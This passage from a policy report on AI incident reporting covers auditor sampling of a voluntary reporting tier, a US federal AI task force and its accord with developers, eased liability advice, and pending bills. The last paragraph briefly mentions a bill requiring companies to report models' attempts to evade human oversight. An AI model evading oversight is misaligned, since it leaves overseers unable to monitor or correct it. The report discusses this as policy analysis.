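Companies would also be tempted to put severe events in the voluntary tier. Auditors could check for this by reviewing a random sample of each company's internal records. If 5% of the events in the voluntary tier belonged in the compulsory one, a random sample of 100 voluntary-tier events would include at least one misclassified event more than 99% of the time. Sampling cannot find events that nobody recorded, so the design still depends on monitoring.

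### The federal process and the bills in Congress

President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in late September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a non-binding accord with the White House that commits them to layers of controls and audits. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the task force has no statutory authority. It can press companies to report, but it cannot itself punish those that don't.

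The task force began in October by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The meeting also started a 120-day period for the task force's work, due to end in mid-February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

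By November the approach had softened. According to an unnamed official cited by the Chinese financial site JRJ, officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months, on the grounds that older standards for acting on cyber incidents could discourage companies from sharing information. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes the same meeting as being about how to get critical infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The two accounts differ on whether AI developers or their potential victims would benefit most. Either way, advice to federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits or action by the states.

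The reporting process was still unfinished. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's blog post and a weak source, says Michael was still working on reporting protocols with AI companies in mid-November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information and clarifying responsibilities for developers and users as future work. On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) mentions one of them, that companies should hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. An older legal basis for sharing information is also in doubt, because the US law on sharing cyber threat information was due to expire in December (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack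 reporting*, 2026).

At the end of November, federal law still did not clearly require companies to report events without harm. Merken and Scarcella describe one bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, and a Senate proposal that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions. Bills that the present Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Concern about AI played a part in the election, according to voter surveys that Uuk relays. The bill on dangerous behaviour would cover some near misses but, as described, not the classifier gap, because no model had tried to evade oversight.
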